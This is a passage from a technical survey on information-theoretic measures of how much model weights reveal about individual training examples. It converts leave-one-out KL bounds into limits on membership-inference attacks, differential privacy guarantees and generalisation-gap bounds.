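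Another option, which takes less compute, is to record the size of each example's updates during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a score for each example in a batch. If the updates from different examples are at right angles, one part of the score is the squared learning rate times the squared length of the example's gradient. The path bound for noisy training adds up similar squared lengths, divided by the noise variance. Mislabelled examples tend to have large values here too. Without added noise, there is no variance to divide by, so the sum is not measured in nats.

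### Why duplicated examples score low

An example with an exact copy in the dataset gets a low score, because training on the copy gives similar weights when the example is removed. A model with one weight shows how large this effect can be. Suppose m copies of an example each contribute a loss of ½(w − 1)², and weight decay adds 0.05w². The total loss is minimized at w = m/(m + 0.1).

| Copies | Change in w when one copy is missing | Change in w when all copies are missing |
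|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.990 |

When a training example appears twice, each copy has a smoothed KL 441 times lower than a single copy would have, although the model depends slightly more on the content they share. According to the formula for linearised networks, the KL is lower because a model trained on one copy already predicts the label of the other.

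Near-duplicates have a similar effect. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) explains that near-copies of a record are likely to be in the training data whether or not the record itself is, so adding the record may change little. The paper therefore examines how all training records, not only the target itself, influence the model's behaviour towards the target. Recomputing the scores helped so much in the pruning experiment because removing one of two copies raises the other's score.

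Duplication matters especially for language models, which often memorise text because it appears many times. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that, in the Pythia models, updates from other training text partly undo the memorisation of duplicated sequences, which is why these sequences need so many repetitions. A model can therefore reproduce a passage that it would never have memorised from one copy, even though each copy's score is close to zero. To measure how much the model reveals about the passage, one has to remove all its copies together, as a single example.

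## Turning the bound into a limit on what an attacker can learn

A value in nats must be converted to show how often an attack can succeed. Suppose an attacker has the weights and every training example except one. The leave-one-out KL limits the attacker's success in a membership test, where the attacker holds a particular record and must decide whether training used it. The unique information limits success in a guessing test, where the attacker knows that the missing example is one of m candidates and must pick the right one.

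### Deciding whether training used an example

The true-positive rate is how often the attacker answers yes when training used the record, and the false-positive rate is how often it answers yes when training did not. Random answers make the two rates equal, so their difference measures what the attacker gains from the weights. The attacker maximises this difference by answering yes whenever the weights are more probable under Q_S than under Q_-i. The maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event.

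Two inequalities limit this distance in terms of the leave-one-out KL:

- Pinsker: difference ≤ √(KL/2)
- Bretagnolle–Huber: difference ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) proves both Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit up to about 1.59 nats, but it places no restriction on the attacker from 2 nats upwards. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit stays below 1 for every finite KL and is never more than √2 times Pinsker's.

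If the two weight distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance, the exact difference is 2Φ(√(KL/2)) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Leave-one-out KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Exact, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.520 |
| 3 | no limit | 0.975 | 0.779 |
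| 10 | no limit | above 0.999 | 0.975 |

The noisy full-batch run of 10,000 steps has a limit of 0.01 nats, so the difference is at most 0.071. This conversion works for each example in each dataset separately, which is not true of the leave-one-out bound on unique information. But the KL must be computed for what the attacker sees, so a smoothed KL gives no protection if the original weights are published.

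An attacker who wants to accuse a company of using a record needs a low false-positive rate, and here the difference is a crude measure. With a KL of 0.01 nats and a false-positive rate of 1%, Pinsker's inequality allows a true-positive rate of 8.1%. We can do better by treating the attacker's answer as a coin that lands on yes or no. Processing the weights into an answer cannot increase the KL, so

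KL( coin with the true-positive rate || coin with the false-positive rate ) ≤ leave-one-out KL.

This lowers the limit from 8.1% to 2.7%, while the best attack on Gaussian weights reaches 1.4%. At 3 nats, the limit is 77% and the best attack on Gaussian weights reaches 55%.

### Guessing an unknown example

Now suppose that the missing example is equally likely to be any of m candidates. If the attacker received weights drawn from the resampled mixture P_-i, without regard to the true candidate, any guess would be right with probability 1/m. The real weights depend on the true candidate. The KL divergence between the real pair of candidate and weights and the pair with unrelated weights is the unique information I. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the event that the guess is right gives

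success rate ≤ 1/m + √(I/2).

Here the quantity I must be the unique information for an example drawn uniformly from the m candidates. The leave-one-out KL, averaged over the candidates, can replace it.

With many candidates, this limit is too loose because it doesn't account for how unlikely a correct guess is by chance. We can get a tighter limit by again comparing two coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the attacker's success rate and one that does so with probability 1/m. This tighter limit is Fano's inequality for equally likely candidates.

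| Candidates | I = 0.01, square root | I = 0.01, Fano | I = 1, square root | I = 1, Fano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.1% | 57.1% | impossible | impossible |
| 10 | 17.1% | 14.5% | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 0.38% | 70.7% | 15.5% |

Two candidates cannot carry a full nat, since the choice between them holds only 0.693.

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, used Fano's inequality to limit how often an attacker could correctly guess a patient's variant of a gene. They fitted a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of the drug warfarin and added Gaussian noise to its weights. The gene has three variants, so they trained three models for each patient, one per variant. Always guessing the most common variant is right 36.7% of the time. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the limit on the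 attacker's success rate is about 43%. The attacks they tried succeeded less often than that, and the noise raised the model's prediction error only moderately.

The same weights can make it easy to tell whether a person took part but hard to guess that person's data, or the reverse. In the earlier heights example, leaving a person out lowers the result by that person's height divided by n. If the noise is set so that r = 0.01, an attacker testing for a person 170 cm tall can get a true-positive rate 60 percentage points above the false-positive rate. But an attacker who knows that the person took part and was either 160 or 180 cm tall guesses right only 54% of the time, against a limit of 55%. In the rare-condition flag example, the weights reveal the condition with certainty, but a membership attacker cannot get the true-positive rate more than 50 percentage points above the false-positive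 rate, because a missing record produces the same flag half the time.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the standard definition of privacy for procedures that use personal data. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets that differ in one example and every set of possible weights,

probability under one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability under the other.

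*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) proves that every replace-one KL is then at most ε²/2. Cuff and Yu give the tightest possible limit, which simplifies to ε × tanh(ε/2). For ε = 1 the two limits are 0.5 and 0.462 nats, but for ε = 8 they are 32 and 7.99 nats. By convexity, either limit also applies to the pointwise unique information of every example.

A small KL does not imply ε-differential privacy, because it limits only the average log ratio. Suppose that training with an example produces a certain set of weights once in 1,000 runs, that training without it does so once in 22 million, and that the distributions otherwise have the same shape. The leave-one-out KL is only 0.009 nats, but those weights are 22,000 times as probable with the example as without it. ε-differential privacy with ε²/2 = 0.009 would cap that ratio at 1.14.

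A looser definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality above. Gaussian noise requires a positive δ because the ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities is unbounded in the tails. If a procedure adds Gaussian noise of fixed covariance to its result and every replace-one KL is at most 0.01 nats, a formula of Bun and Steinke gives ε = 0.75 with δ of one in a million. The formula also requires the log ratio to have light tails, which a small KL alone does not guarantee, as the telltale weights show.

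Averaging over examples weakens the guarantee further, as Feldman and Steinke warn about ALKL stability. In the earlier example, the average divergence was 0.01 nats, but one person's was 10. If the weights are Gaussian, a membership attacker could reach a difference of 0.975 between true and false positive rates for that person, while the same calculation using the average gives 0.056.

A worst-case guarantee, however, is a poor guide to the risk to a particular record, because a single ε covers every possible dataset and query. Ye and colleagues use this point to argue for leave-one-out measures. In the warfarin experiment, the noise that kept the attacker below 43% corresponded to an ε of about 2, which suggests a much larger leak.

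### Taking the worst case of unique information

Cuff and Yu turned unique information into a privacy definition by requiring a bound on it that holds for every data distribution. A procedure satisfies ε-mutual-information differential privacy if I(W; Z_i | S_-i) is at most ε nats for every example i and every joint distribution of the dataset, including those with dependent examples.

The definition is stronger than (ε, δ)-differential privacy but weaker than a limit on every replace-one KL, which is weaker than ε-differential privacy. The differences show up in a procedure that publishes one record with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise publishes nothing. Let N be the number of values the record can take.

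| Definition | Level that this procedure meets |
|---|---|
| ε-differential privacy | None |
| Limit on every replace-one KL | None, since the KL is infinite |
| Mutual-information differential privacy | 0.001 × ln N |
| (0, δ)-differential privacy | δ = 0.001 |

For ten billion possible values, the third row is 0.023 nats. If the record is a real number, N is infinite and the procedure fails that definition too, although δ is still 0.001. Cuff and Yu prove that mutual-information differential privacy and (ε, δ)-differential privacy are equivalent when either the examples or the outputs have finitely many possible values. The conversion between them depends on the number of possible values.

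Bounding the unique information in the worst case over data distributions makes a membership guarantee possible. Suppose a fair coin chooses between any two datasets that differ in one example. The unique information is then the information the weights reveal about the coin, so by the two-candidate limit an attacker guesses it with probability at most ½ + √(ε/2). The best attacker's success rate is one half plus half the total variation distance between the two weight distributions, so that distance is at most √(2ε) for any such pair of datasets. Unique information under one particular data distribution gives no such guarantee, because that distribution may almost never produce the pair.

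Even this definition protects only single records. Cuff and Yu describe a procedure for two records that, with a small probability, publishes their common value if they match and reports a mismatch if they do not. Someone who knows one record learns at most whether the other matches it, which is little information on average, but someone who knows neither can learn an unlimited amount when the two are copies. Under ε-differential privacy, changing both records changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(2ε), so duplicated text is still protected, though less with each copy.

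In *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023) collect results showing that the same classes of prediction problems can be learned under approximate differential privacy and under forms of KL and mutual-information stability. They call this equivalence weak because a learning rule that satisfies one definition need not satisfy another. A low measured KL therefore does not make an existing model differentially private.

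### Membership attacks on language models

Published attacks on language models give some idea of how exposed individual training texts are, but the attackers know much less than the informed adversary. They do not have the other training examples, and they usually work from the probabilities the model assigns to a text.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on random subsets of a web text dataset. Their attack, LiRA, compares a model's loss on a text with those of 128 reference models, some trained with the text and some without. They report the AUC, the probability that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unused one, so 0.5 is chance. For models that saw the standard amount of data once, the AUC ranged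 from 0.547 to 0.699. Ten passes over the data raised it to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights.

For many texts, the probability of detection was close to one half, and its standard deviation averaged 0.143, so changing the random seed could change whether a text was detected. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that the examples flagged at very low false-positive rates vary between runs, although the overall ranking remains informative.

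The OLMo 2 experiment could use the twin model as the reference, an advantage no real attacker has. Even so, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports an AUC of 0.767 for documents seen once, and a true-positive rate of only 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the true-positive rate to 52% for StackExchange posts, but it was still only 5.5% for arXiv papers. In matched groups of arXiv papers, the rate rose with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though each repeated group had only about 100 pairs.

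The same study found that after one exposure, a document's log-likelihood rose 0.0221 nats per token more than its unused partner's. This is about 90 nats over 4,096 tokens, but it is a change in likelihood, not a leave-one-out KL.

The AUC, however, gives a lower limit on a KL. If no threshold achieves a difference above v between the two rates, the AUC is at most ½ + v − v²/2. Each study selected its texts at random, so we can use Pinsker's inequality to turn a lower limit on v into a lower limit on the replace-one KL, averaged over texts and over the rest of the training data. The highest single-pass AUC of Hayes and colleagues implies that v is at least 0.22 and this average is at least 0.10 nats. For the OLMo documents, the figures are about 0.32 and 0.20 nats.

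The true averages may be far higher, since an informed adversary could do better than either attack. In the OLMo experiment, the side effects of the other added documents varied widely from one document to another. This variation makes single documents harder to detect, but an attacker who knew all the other examples and could train with and without just one document would not face it.

An attacker who can detect a training text also cannot necessarily recover it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for the 140-million-weight model, 713 were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues tested whether the model would continue each text correctly for 50 tokens, given the first 50. Even for the easiest training text, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Recovering a text is harder than detecting it because the attacker has to find one continuation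 among a huge number of possibilities, rather than choose between two answers.

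## Turning the bound into a generalisation guarantee

A model can do systematically better on its training examples than on new ones only if its weights W depend on those examples. Limiting the information W contains about them therefore also limits the generalisation gap, which is the expected loss on fresh data minus the average loss on the training data. If W were independent of a training example Z_i, the expected loss on Z_i would equal that on a fresh example, so the gap depends only on how W depends on each example individually. The leave-one-out KL bounds a quantity larger than this individual dependence, and a chain of inequalities connects the two.

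### The chain of inequalities

For independent examples,

sum of I(W; Z_i) ≤ I(W; S) ≤ sum of I(W; Z_i | S_-i) ≤ sum of E[ KL(Q_S || Q_-i) ].

The last inequality is the leave-one-out bound applied to each example. The other two have a common proof. Let A be any group of the other examples. Since Z_i is independent of A, I(W; Z_i | A) equals the information about Z_i in W and A together, so adding examples to A cannot decrease it. Its smallest value is therefore I(W; Z_i), when A is empty, and its largest is the unique information, when A is S_-i. By the chain rule, I(W; S) is the sum of the terms I(W; Z_i | Z_1, …, Z_(i−1)), each of which lies between these extremes. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, prove the first inequality this way, while Feldman and Steinke prove the second by convexity.

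The noisy average shows how much the four quantities can differ. With 100 examples of variance 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, W has variance 0.02, half from the data and half from the noise, so I(W; S) is ½ ln 2. Fixing one example removes 0.0001 of that variance, so I(W; Z_i) is ½ ln(0.02/0.0199).

| Quantity | Total in nats |
|---|---|
| Sum of I(W; Z_i) | 0.251 |
| I(W; S) | 0.347 |
| Sum of unique informations | 0.498 |
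| Sum of mean leave-one-out KLs | 0.505 |

In the exclusive-or example, the first three are 0, 0.693 and 1.386 nats.

If the examples are not independent, the first two inequalities in the chain can both fail. In the earlier database of identical bits, publishing the bit makes I(W; S) and every I(W; Z_i) equal to ln 2, while every example's unique information is zero.

### From information to the gap

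The step from nats to losses uses a variational formula for the KL divergence. For any function f,

KL(P || Q) ≥ E_P[f] − ln E_Q[e^f],

provided that the last expectation is finite. To prove it, reweight Q by e^f and rescale the result into a probability distribution Q_f. The right side then equals KL(P || Q) − KL(P || Q_f), and a divergence is never negative.

The loss must also not fluctuate too wildly. It is R-sub-Gaussian if, for all fixed weights w and every number λ,

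ln E[ e^(λ(ℓ(w, Z) − E ℓ(w, Z))) ] ≤ λ²R²/2,

where Z is a fresh example. A normally distributed loss with standard deviation R meets this condition exactly. Any loss between a and b meets it with R = (b − a)/2, so R is ½ for a loss between 0 and 1.

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let P be the joint distribution of S and W. Let Q be the same pair with W taken from training on another, independent dataset. Then KL(P || Q) = I(W; S).
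2. Let g be the expected loss of W on fresh data minus its average loss on S. Its mean is the generalisation gap under P and zero under Q.
3. Under Q, g averages n independent fluctuations, so ln E_Q[e^(λg)] ≤ λ²R²/(2n).
4. Putting f = λg into the variational formula gives I(W; S) ≥ λ × gap − λ²R²/(2n). The best choice, λ = n × gap/R², makes the right side n × gap²/(2R²).

Rearranging gives the bound that Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved by extending a result of Russo and Zou for finitely many possible models:

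|gap| ≤ √( 2R² I(W; S)/n ).

By the chain, I(W; S)/n is at most the leave-one-out KL averaged over examples and datasets, so

|gap| ≤ √( 2R² × average leave-one-out KL ).

For a loss between 0 and 1, this bound is √(KL/2), the same expression as Pinsker's limit on a membership attack. For the noisy average, the gap is at most 0.042 using I(W; S) and at most 0.050 using the leave-one-out KL. For the noisy full-batch run of 10,000 steps, with at most 0.01 nats per example, the gap is at most 0.071.

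Bu and colleagues sharpen the result by applying the argument to one example at a time:

|gap| ≤ (1/n) × [ √(2R² I(W; Z_1)) + … + √(2R² I(W; Z_n)) ].

This lowers the limit for the noisy average to 0.035. The per-example bound is never worse than the bound from I(W; S), because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. When training treats all examples alike, every I(W; Z_i) is the same, so these two quantities are equal and the gain comes entirely from the first link of the chain.

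The gain can be very large. Without noise, the average of 100 Gaussian examples has infinite I(W; S) and infinite leave-one-out KL, while I(W; Z_i) is only 0.005 nats. The per-example bound is then 0.050, and the other two bounds are infinite. But I(W; Z_i) is harder to estimate because it requires averaging over all the other examples, which for a neural network means training on many fresh datasets, whereas the leave-one-out KL lets an analyst work with the dataset at hand.

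With squared error, no single R covers all weights, because the loss's fluctuations grow without limit as w moves away from the data. Bu and colleagues address this by constraining the fluctuations only for weights and examples drawn independently of each other, and by allowing tails heavier than sub-Gaussian ones.

Training on altered copies of the examples, such as slightly rotated images, can also reduce the information. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) extends both bounds to this technique, called data augmentation. Larger alterations can leave less information about the originals in the weights, but they also move the training data away from the real distribution, which the extended bound penalises.

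### How fast the limit shrinks

If every leave-one-out KL shrinks as 1/n², the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as 1/n. The noisy average achieves this rate when the noise level stays fixed as n grows. If the noise shrinks as 1/√n, at the same rate as the sampling error, each KL shrinks only as 1/n and the bound as 1/√n.

To compare these bounds with a true generalisation gap, let the loss be 1 if an example lies more than one unit from W and 0 otherwise.

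| Examples | Noise | Limit from leave-one-out KL | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.0048 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

With fixed noise, the bound is about ten times the true generalisation gap at both sample sizes. With shrinking noise, the ratio grows from ten to a hundred, because the true gap still falls as 1/n but the bound does not.

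The square root causes this mismatch. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, 2023) describes the same mismatch for the noiseless Gaussian mean with squared error, where the per-example bound falls as 1/√n and the true gap as 1/n. Under an additional condition on the loss, Wu derives bounds whose rate depends directly on the mutual information instead of its square root.

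For a loss between 0 and 1, there is also a bound without a square root that needs no such condition. Feldman and Steinke take it from McAllester's work on PAC-Bayes bounds, an older family that compares the distribution of trained models with a fixed reference. For any λ > ½,

expected fresh loss ≤ ( expected training loss + λ I(W; S)/n ) / ( 1 − 1/(2λ) ).

If the model fits its training data perfectly, λ = 1 is best and the expected fresh loss is at most 2 I(W; S)/n. An average leave-one-out KL of 0.005 nats then guarantees an expected fresh loss of at most 0.01, compared with 0.05 from the square-root bound. When the training loss is substantial, the square-root bound is often better, because the denominator in this bound inflates the training loss.

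### When a few examples account for most of the KL

Taking the square root of the average leakage also gives a loose bound when a few examples account for most of the leakage. If typical datasets resemble the earlier case, in which one person among 1,000 accounts for all 10 nats, the formula limits the gap to 0.071, far more than a single example can contribute.

*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* sketches an argument that handles this case better. It compares three expected losses:

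- the loss on Z_i of weights trained with Z_i;
- the loss on Z_i of weights trained without it;
- the loss on fresh data of weights trained with Z_i.

Weights trained without Z_i have the same expected loss on Z_i as on fresh data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, including Z_i in training changes either expected loss by at most the total variation distance between Q_S and Q_-i. The generalisation gap is therefore at most twice that distance, averaged over examples and datasets. Since the distance never exceeds 1, the exposed person contributes at most 2/1,000, and the gap is at most 0.002.

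When the leakage is spread evenly, the factor of two makes this version worse. For the noisy average, with Pinsker's inequality in place of the exact distance, it gives 0.080 instead of 0.050.

### Where the KL and the gap coincide

For Gibbs posteriors, the KL divergence exactly equals a difference in losses. A Gibbs posterior has density proportional to a prior times e^(−γ × total loss), where a larger γ means a closer fit to the data. Xu and Raginsky show that it minimises the average training loss plus a penalty, KL(Q_S || prior)/(γn). On average, KL(Q_S || prior) is at least I(W; S).

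As before, the log ratio of the two densities depends on the weights only through ℓ_i(w), the loss on example i:

ln( Q_S(w)/Q_-i(w) ) = −γ ℓ_i(w) − ln C,

where C does not depend on w. Averaging this over Q_S gives KL(Q_S || Q_-i). Averaging its negative over Q_-i gives KL(Q_-i || Q_S). In the sum of the two, ln C cancels:

KL(Q_S || Q_-i) + KL(Q_-i || Q_S) = γ × ( E[ℓ_i] under Q_-i − E[ℓ_i] under Q_S ).

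The bracketed expression is the rise in the example's expected loss when training leaves it out. The identity holds for every dataset and every example. In the one-weight model with 10,000 examples and γ = 1, leaving out an example at a distance of 2 from the mean of the others raises its expected loss by 0.0004. The two divergences are about 0.0002 nats each, as in the earlier calculations.

Leave-one-out cross-validation measures this rise, so for a true Gibbs posterior an analyst can bound the leave-one-out KL by comparing losses, without estimating densities.

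Averaged over datasets, the rise is not quite the generalisation gap, because the left-out example tests a model trained on n − 1 examples. Replacing the example instead of removing it avoids the mismatch. If S′ is S with a fresh draw in the i-th place, the normalising constants of the two posteriors cancel on average, and

E[ KL(Q_S || Q_S′) ] = γ × gap.

Wang and colleagues proved in 2016 that, for a given γ, a Gibbs posterior has a small generalisation gap exactly when its average replace-one KL is small. Other learners can have a small gap and a large KL. For example, copying a training record into weights that never affect a prediction would leave the gap unchanged but make the KL infinite.

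With γ included, the earlier formula for the leave-one-out KL of a Gibbs posterior becomes ln E[e^(γℓ_i)] − γ E[ℓ_i]. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, this is at most γ²/8 by Hoeffding's lemma, which also gives R = ½ for such losses. The leave-one-out bound then limits the gap to γ/4. Xu and Raginsky quote a limit of γ/2, which they write as γ/(2n) because their γ multiplies the average loss instead of the total. Neither limit shrinks with more data if γ stays fixed. The actual KL usually does shrink, because the posterior concentrates and the loss on any one example varies less between draws from it.

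### Reusing one dataset for many questions

Feldman and Steinke needed a generalisation guarantee for adaptive data analysis, where each question about a dataset can depend on earlier answers. Their questions are statistical queries, in which the analyst supplies a function with values between 0 and 1 and asks for its mean over the data distribution.

If an analyst fixes k queries in advance, they can answer all of them using plain averages over n examples, with error of order √(ln k/n). If the analyst chooses queries based on earlier answers, the error can rise to order √(k/n). Suppose 1,000 people have random yes-or-no outcomes and 1,000 random yes-or-no features. An analyst asks how often each feature agrees with the outcome, reverses the features that agree less than half the time, and predicts by majority vote. The vote is right for about 79% of these people but only 50% of new ones.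 Each answer was nearly correct, but the vote combined their chance errors in the same direction.

ALKL stability suits this problem because it composes, meaning that the stability levels of successive procedures add up. If a first procedure is ε-ALKL stable, and a second is ε′-ALKL stable whatever answer y it receives from the first, then the two together are (ε + ε′)-ALKL stable. The proof uses the same chain rule as the path bound for noisy training:

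KL of both answers = KL of the first answer + E[ KL of the second answer given y ].

Here y comes from the run on the full dataset, so its distribution is the same whichever example is left out. For each y, the second term therefore averages to at most ε′ over the examples. With the KL divergence in the opposite direction, y would come from the run without example i, so its distribution would change with i and this step would fail.

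Adding up mutual informations directly would be harder, because earlier answers can make independent examples dependent, and even a very stable procedure can reveal a lot about dependent examples. Feldman and Steinke give the case of a dataset on which the true answer is either 0 for every example or 1 for every example. An answer with noise of variance 1 then reveals a constant amount of information, however large n is, even though changing one example shifts the answer by only 1/n.

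### Noise scaled to each query

The procedure computes the query's mean μ and variance σ² on the dataset and returns μ plus Gaussian noise of variance

max( σ²/t, 1/T ),

where t and T are settings that trade accuracy against stability. Leaving out example i shifts the mean by (μ − ψ(Z_i))/(n − 1), where ψ is the query. Averaged over the examples, the squared shift is σ²/(n − 1)². Dividing by twice the noise variance σ²/t cancels σ² and leaves t/(2(n − 1)²). The noise level itself also changes slightly when an example is missing, and the minimum of 1/T keeps this effect small. With suitable settings, each answer is t/n²-ALKL stable and k answers together are kt/n²-ALKL stable.

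Averaging over examples matters most when a query is 1 for a single example and 0 for the rest, because almost all of the KL then comes from removing that example.

For suitable t and T, and with τ² = √(2k ln(2k))/n, their main theorem guarantees

E[ largest value over the queries of |answer − true mean| / max(τ × sd, τ²) ] ≤ 4,

where sd is the query's standard deviation over the data distribution. The generalisation gap accounts for half of the 4 and the added noise for the other half. To cover the largest error, the proof picks out the worst query after the last answer. This choice uses only the answers and the data distribution, so it cannot increase any KL divergence.

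With 100,000 examples and 1,000 queries, τ is 0.035. For queries whose standard deviation is well above τ, the theorem limits the expected largest error to 0.14 standard deviations. Giving each query its own 100 fresh examples would also be safe, but the largest of the 1,000 errors would be about 0.34 standard deviations.

### Why the guarantee holds only on average

Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even if a procedure occasionally allows severe overfitting. Suppose each example is a random byte, which carries ln 256, or 5.5 nats, of information, and a procedure publishes the entire dataset with probability 0.18% and nothing otherwise. Its unique information is 0.01 nats per example, yet an analyst can overfit completely in the runs where the dataset is published. Collecting more examples does not make those runs less likely.

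Feldman and Steinke prove a general limit of this kind. If an event has probability δ when the data are independent of the output, its probability on the data actually used is at most

( I(W; S) + ln 2 ) / ln(1/δ).

If an event would have a one-in-a-million probability under independence, its probability can be as high as 12% with 1 nat of mutual information. For the query-answering procedure, Markov's inequality turns the bound of 4 on the expected value into a bound of 40 that holds with at least 90% probability.

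*On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with maximal leakage, a stricter measure based on how much the output can improve an attacker's chance of guessing any property of the data. A limit on maximal leakage makes the probability of a large gap fall exponentially with n.

An expected gap can also be small because positive and negative gaps cancel. Xu and Raginsky cover this case with a bound on the expected absolute value,

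E|fresh loss − training loss| ≤ √( 2R² (I(W; S) + ln 2)/n ),

which is 0.072 for the noisy average. An extra term of this kind is unavoidable, because the average loss on a finite dataset fluctuates even if the weights ignore the data. Liu and colleagues state the bound for the absolute value without the ln 2. That version cannot be right, since it would rule out any fluctuation when I(W; S) is zero.

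### Leaving out many examples

An analyst may not need to add noise if each answer uses only a small random part of the data. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* studies queries that draw w random examples from the dataset and return one of r possible answers. The 2023 conference version analysed them by leaving out one example, which made its bound weaker by a factor of ln n. A 2024 revision removed that factor by leaving out many examples at once.

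The difference is clearest for a query that looks at one random example and returns yes or no. Suppose only one example produces a yes, so the answer is yes with probability 1/n. Removing that example makes a yes impossible, so the KL is infinite unless the reference procedure sometimes returns a random answer. It can do this only about once in n² runs, because doing it more often would make it fit other datasets badly. The KL from removing that example is then about (ln(2n) − 1)/n, which averages to 11.2/n² over all the examples when n is 100,000.

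If we now leave out a random half of the dataset and let the reference return a random answer once in n runs, it gives "yes" a probability within a small factor of 1/n, whether or not the crucial example is in the remaining half. The average KL is then about 0.39/n, or 0.8/n² for each example left out.

To turn this stability into a limit on information, the paper tracks how uncertain half of the examples remain for someone who knows the other half. Each answer reduces this uncertainty by at most its leave-half-out KL, even if earlier answers have made the examples dependent. More generally, when the dataset starts with independent examples and m of them are left out,

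I(S; all answers) ≤ (n/m) × expected sum of the stability levels.

When half the dataset is left out, each query contributes at most 4w(r − 1)/n nats. A million yes-or-no answers, each from one random example out of 100,000, therefore reveal at most 40 nats about the dataset. If the analyst then chooses any function with values between 0 and 1, its mean on the dataset differs from its true mean by at most 0.014 in expectation.

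The paper suggests that stochastic gradient descent could benefit too, since it already works on random batches. But the limit grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, and a gradient has far too many possible values unless the program rounds it very coarsely.

When every query uses a single random example, the paper also bounds the probability of a large error, rather than only the average error. Drawing one example from the whole dataset is the same as choosing a random group of examples and drawing one from that group. If the error on the whole dataset were large, the error on many of the groups would have to be large too. The paper proves that, although the analyst's choices link the groups, the groups are no more likely to have large errors together than independent groups would be. The probability of a large error on the whole dataset therefore falls exponentially with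 the number of groups. For queries that use several examples at once, the paper conjectures a similar result but does not prove it.

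## A bounded variant, and problems where information bounds fail

The leave-one-out KL can be infinite for a model that hardly overfits. This happens with the earlier learner that outputs its first training example, a real number, and ignores the rest. Only one of the n examples affects the output, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the generalisation gap is at most 1/n. But removing that example always changes the output, so the leave-one-out KL is infinite.

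Steinke and Zakynthinou point to a less artificial case, threshold functions, which label a number 1 if it lies above some cut-off and 0 otherwise. Classical theory guarantees that a learner that fits its data with such a function does well on new data. Yet if the numbers can come from an infinite set, there is no limit to how much such a learner's output can reveal about its dataset under the worst data distribution.

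### A known pool with hidden choices

Steinke and Zakynthinou's remedy is the pool version introduced at the start, where hidden coin tosses pick one training example from each of n known pairs. Writing I for the information that the weights carry about all the tosses, they prove for losses between 0 and 1 that

|gap| ≤ √(2I/n)

and

expected fresh loss ≤ 2 × expected training loss + 3I/n.

The first-example learner reveals only ln 2 nats about the tosses, so with 1,000 examples the first inequality limits its gap to 0.037.

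The cap of n ln 2 on I only bounds the gap by √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which isn't useful because the gap can't exceed 1. A useful bound requires showing that I is well below the cap. If the output depends on only k selected examples, I is at most k ln(2n). For a class of yes-or-no classifiers, some learner that minimises the training error has I ≤ d ln n + 2, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, this limit is 94 nats. If this learner makes no training errors, its expected error rate on new data is at most 2.8%.

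### Leaving one member of the pool out

The coin tosses are hard to handle for a neural network because each pool allows 2^n training sets. Rammal, Achille and colleagues (*On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*, 2022) reduce these to n by taking a known pool S of n examples, leaving out a random member U and training on the other n − 1. The loo-CMI is the information that the weights carry about U. It can't exceed ln n, since U has only n possible values.

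For a particular pool,

loo-CMI = (1/n) × [ KL(Q_-1 || M) + … + KL(Q_-n || M) ],

where M is the equal mixture of Q_-1, …, Q_-n. M plays the part that the resampled mixture plays in unique information, but it needs no fresh draws from the data distribution.

The convexity step that gave the replace-one bound on unique information works here too:

loo-CMI ≤ average over i and j of KL(Q_-i || Q_-j).

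The datasets S_-i and S_-j differ in one example, so each term with i ≠ j is a replace-one KL. Rammal and colleagues also prove a tighter bound:

loo-CMI ≤ −average over i of ln( average over j of e^(−KL(Q_-i || Q_-j)) ).

The j = i term in the inner average is e^0 = 1, so this bound never exceeds ln n. For the noisy average with a pool of 100 examples of variance 1 and noise of 0.001, the first bound is 101 nats, while this one is at most 4.6.

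Any distribution that doesn't depend on U can also replace M, by the argument behind the leave-one-out bound. One such choice is Q_S, the result of training on the whole pool:

loo-CMI ≤ average over i of KL(Q_-i || Q_S).

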